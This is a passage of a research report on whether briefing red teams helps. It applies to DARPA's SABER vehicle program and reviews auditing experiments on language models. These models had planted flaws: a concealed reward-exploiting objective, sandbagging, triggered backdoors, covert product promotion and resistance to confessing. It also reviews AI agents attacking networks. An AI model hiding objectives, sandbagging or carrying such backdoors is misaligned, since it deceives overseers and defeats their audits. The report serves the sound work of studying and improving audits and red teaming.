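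Another difference is that SABER's red team has to deliver its own attacks, for instance by breaking into a sensor or putting a patch in the vehicle's path, whereas Gray Swan placed each entrant's text where the agent would read it. A patch can fail because of glare or because the vehicle takes another route, neither of which affects text in an email.

SABER will also allow far fewer tries than the competition did. At ten runs a day, the red team gets 70 runs in a seven-day experiment. If an attack on the vehicle were as hard as one on Opus, with an independent 0.5 percent chance of success on each run, the team would have about a 30 percent chance of succeeding at least once. SABER's performers will have to do most of their searching for attacks on surrogates, while entrants in the competition could search on the target.

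DARPA told a bidder that a crowdsourced team would be difficult to use because the red teaming takes place on site. A crowd could still attack an unclassified surrogate between events, perhaps a simulator with a public detector, and the performers could then try the best ideas on the vehicle. The results would depend on how closely the simulator matched the vehicle's cameras and surroundings.

SABER could also copy the competition's practice of rerunning successful attacks on the model where they first worked. Suppose a patch works on the surrogate vehicle once, then in 60 percent of repeat runs, and works on the target in 45 percent. The patch seems to lose more than half its effect in the move to the target if the first success is the baseline, but only a quarter if the repeat runs are. The rest of the failures come from the patch being unreliable on any vehicle.

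## Experiments that varied what testers knew

A few research experiments have compared an informed team with an uninformed one on the same target, which neither the government tests nor Gray Swan's competition did. Several are audits, in which one group plants a flaw in a model and another group, the auditors, searches for it.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

For an audit that Anthropic ran in March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a language model a flaw (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model came to pursue high scores in general, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes that didn't call for it. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

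Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had its weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with inside access found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams probed the model with unusual prompts, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret.

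Access to the weights and training data probably helped, but four teams are too few to show it. If exactly one team was going to fail regardless of access, because of weaker skills or bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the weights from that of the training data, since every team had both or neither.

The training data may have been unusually useful in this case because it included documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit, which a team could find by searching. The training images for a SABER vehicle would contain no written account of a flaw, and would mainly help the red team build a better surrogate.

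### Repeating the audit with an AI agent

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor because people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user or subtly favoring Russia's interests, in 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, with the same text limit each time. This keeps the auditor's skill and time constant, so differences between the tools are easier to see.

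With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the planted behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. The best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped much less. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 points on models with stronger training against confessing.

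These results make it less likely that the weights alone explain the outcome in March 2025. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and skilled people may make much better use of a model's internals. None of the agent's tools gave it the training data.

One comparison resembles giving a red team documents in advance. In some runs, the agent could read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, another automated auditor, had held with the target.

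| Planted behavior | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
| All 14 behaviors | 35.5% | 30.9% |

The summaries helped the agent find one flaw but often made it miss another that it nearly always found without them. In runs where it read them, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. A human team might treat old findings more skeptically, but a Pentagon cyber team that starts from an earlier test report could narrow its search in the same way.

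### Giving one team more access partway through

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AISI-led audit in which three or four auditors tried to identify which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities during tests. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models without permission to train them, and classified one of the five correctly. The same auditors then spent another 80 hours with that permission and classified two correctly, the same score they would have got by accusing all five.

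The extra access probably helped, because training the models on a single correct answer exposed a sandbagger that the auditors had missed. But the auditors also had more time and already knew the models. Taylor and colleagues didn't tell them their first score between the phases, which at least stopped them from using it to revise their answers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't offer statistical guarantees with one team and so few models.

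### What the hints were worth

For *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) split into two teams and played six rounds. In each round, one team prepared two models that behaved almost identically on ordinary inputs, with a flaw planted in one of them. The other team tried to identify the compromised model and its flaw. The first team also supplied hints.

In the first round, the compromised model labeled pictures with a small red triangle in the corner as trucks. The planters had added the triangle to 20 percent of its training images. Guessing which of the two models was compromised would be right half the time. The auditors' best method computed small changes to ordinary images and picked the model that those changes fooled more easily. They also added random noise to the images and measured how each model's accuracy fell.

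| Method | No hint | Hint about image colors | Hint that trucks were overrepresented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed changes | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| Random noise | 58% | Not reported | 54% |

The auditors tested the computed changes on 50 pairs of models. The hint about trucks corrected nine wrong answers and spoiled none. If the hint had made no difference, and each of those nine answers was as likely to get worse as better, the chance of all nine improving would be 1 in 512. This is good evidence that the hint helped that method. The same hint didn't help the noise method, so a fact's value depends on whether the team has a tool that can use it. The auditors had not discovered the triangle, even though they got all 50 answers right with the hint.

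The later rounds are harder to interpret.

| Round | Planted flaw | Hint behind the main finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weak resistance to adversarial images | None | Identified the right model |
| 3 | Secret instructions containing a user's personal data | None | Recovered the instructions |
| 4 | False cures for incurable diseases | The models write different stories about a child with cancer | Noticed happier endings, but did not find the false cures |
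| 5 | Covert promotion of Tide detergent | One model may influence consumers | Found the promotion |
| 6 | No knowledge of Harry Potter | One model doesn't know certain literature | Found the missing books |

The flaw, the hints and some of the models changed from round to round, so it is impossible to tell how much each hint helped. In round 4, the auditors identified the compromised model without any hint, because its training had left extra components in the network. In round 6, the hint revealed much of the answer. The auditors only had to measure the probability each model assigned to the titles of 1,000 popular books, and the titles of J.K. Rowling's books stood out.

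The auditors also improved with practice. Balappanawar and colleagues write that their auditors made poor use of the hints in round 4 and refined their approach in round 5. Because there was only one team of auditors, a result that seems to come from a better hint could easily come from experience. One hint in round 3 may also have been wrong. It named a different base model from the one the paper says the planters used, though the auditors solved that round without using the hint.

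### Agents that attack running software

Some experiments from 2026 test attacks instead of audits and are better controlled. In *ProtoArena*, Miao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 80 small networks with vulnerabilities that depend on how several programs interact. AI agents running five models attacked each network, with one of three amounts of information in each run. The goal, scoring and budget stayed the same, and every run started from a clean copy of the network.

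| Information given | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness, layout and step-by-step guidance | 48.8% | 37.5% | 35.0% | 32.5% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| Weakness and layout | 35.0% | 25.0% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 21.3% | 25.8% |
| Access points, rules and goal only | 12.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 10.5% |

Withholding the step-by-step guidance lowered success by about 10 percentage points on average, and withholding the weakness and layout as well lowered it by another 15. Miao and colleagues ran each combination only once, but all five models showed the same pattern. On the eight email tasks, however, four of the five models scored the same at every level of information.

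The middle level probably includes more than SABER's general information will, because the agent learns which weakness to look for. A contractor might learn how a vehicle's parts connect without learning where they fail. In the experiment, the agent gets either both the layout and the weakness or neither, so the results can't show how much knowing the layout alone helps.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, varied only whether agents could read the target's source code. They did 600 runs on 20 programs, half with the code and half without, using the same prompts, tools and budgets. The agents found and proved the vulnerability in 67.0 percent of runs with the code and 32.7 percent without it. The programs were small enough for an agent to read easily, so the code could help less on a large military system if the team has only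 a few days.

The study also compared a single agent with a group of three that worked separately, counting only the group's best result. The group scored 20.0 points higher without the code and 6.7 points higher with it. Several independent attempts can therefore make up for some missing information, although the group cost about two and a half times as much per proven vulnerability.

Other tests change both what attackers know and other conditions from one level to the next. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) measures how often attackers can trick AI agents with false identities and similar deceptions. The attackers' success rate rose from 16.3 to 19.9 percent over three levels. However, the higher levels gave attackers more personal information and also made it harder for the agent to check their claims, so the increase could come from either change.

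### Why a planted flaw is a different problem

Auditors in these experiments know that there is something to find, or at least that there may be. A red team attacking a fielded vehicle doesn't know whether a practical attack exists, and if it finds nothing, nobody can look up what it missed. Audit scoring can also be too narrow for real use. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their agent might find a genuine problem in the original model, which would not count because nobody had planted it.

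Planted flaws may also be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. The researchers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of extra training, which can leave a distinct trace in the model. A vehicle's detector might misread a patch because of millions of small adjustments from ordinary training, which leave no single trace. However, researchers can train a language model to hide its planted flaw, while a vision model's weaknesses aren't hidden in this way.

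The percentages above are poor estimates of how much a briefing would help SABER's red team, even where the comparison itself is sound. An auditor only has to describe the flaw correctly, but SABER's red team also has to carry out its attack. Facts about the route or the cameras wouldn't help an audit but might decide whether the attack works. The software experiments are closer to SABER because the agents had to produce a working attack, but they didn't have to cope with weather or a moving target.

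### How a government program could measure it

DARPA plans to vary access levels during SABER. To measure the value of information, it would also have to assign the information at random among otherwise similar teams and keep experience with the target from distorting the result.

In *The Tularosa study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues had over 130 human red teamers attack a network for two days, and varied whether it contained decoys and whether participants were told to expect them. Participants worked on identical copies of the network, according to *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), and some were warned about decoys when there were none. *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) reports that participants who knew about the deception took much longer to act. Advance information can evidently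 slow a team down, so a program shouldn't assume that a briefing will help.

SABER could use two vehicles with different cameras and models, and have each team attack both. The organizers would draw lots to divide the teams among four groups:

| Group | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vehicle A with briefing | Vehicle B without |
| 2 | Vehicle A without | Vehicle B with briefing |
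| 3 | Vehicle B with briefing | Vehicle A without |
| 4 | Vehicle B without | Vehicle A with briefing |

Comparing each team's briefed and unbriefed results removes most of the effect of differences in skill between teams. Both briefed and unbriefed teams test each vehicle, and half the teams do their briefed test first, so an easier vehicle or improvement with practice would not favor either condition. The vehicles have to be different enough that a briefing on one reveals little about the other. All teams should have the same tools and the same total time, including reading time, and the organizers should freeze both models. If the tools improve between exercises, the results will again mix the effect of better information with the effect of better tools.

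SABER may have too few teams to measure the effect of a briefing. Suppose a briefing lets teams slow the vehicle by an extra 1 meter per second on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between teams. The program would need about 20 teams for an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, and DARPA has three publicly known SABER contractors. Running more trials with the same few teams would measure those teams more precisely, but wouldn't show whether others would benefit.

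An experiment with twenty participants is realistic if they work alone. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes three experiments, each with 19 or 20 skilled attackers who spent two eight-hour days on a simulated network. SABER could recruit a similar number to design patches in a simulator, then test a few patches from both briefed and unbriefed participants on a vehicle. This would measure how much a briefing helps individuals, who may benefit more from it than a team that can pool what its members already know.

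SABER's organizers would also want to know which facts affect the results. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents 898 software attack tasks in which each piece of information about the vulnerability can be given or withheld separately. SABER could do the same with the camera specifications, the model's architecture and a sample of training images. These three facts can be combined into eight briefings, ranging from none of the facts to all three. If the organizers assign the eight briefings evenly, half the participants get each fact, and everyone's results can be used to compare participants with and without each one.

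Measuring how the facts work together would take many more participants. AI agents could try all eight briefings hundreds of times in the simulator, starting fresh each time, and people could then test only the facts that seem to matter most. The agents might overlook a fact that an experienced patch designer would use, so the organizers should include at least one fact that the designers ask for.
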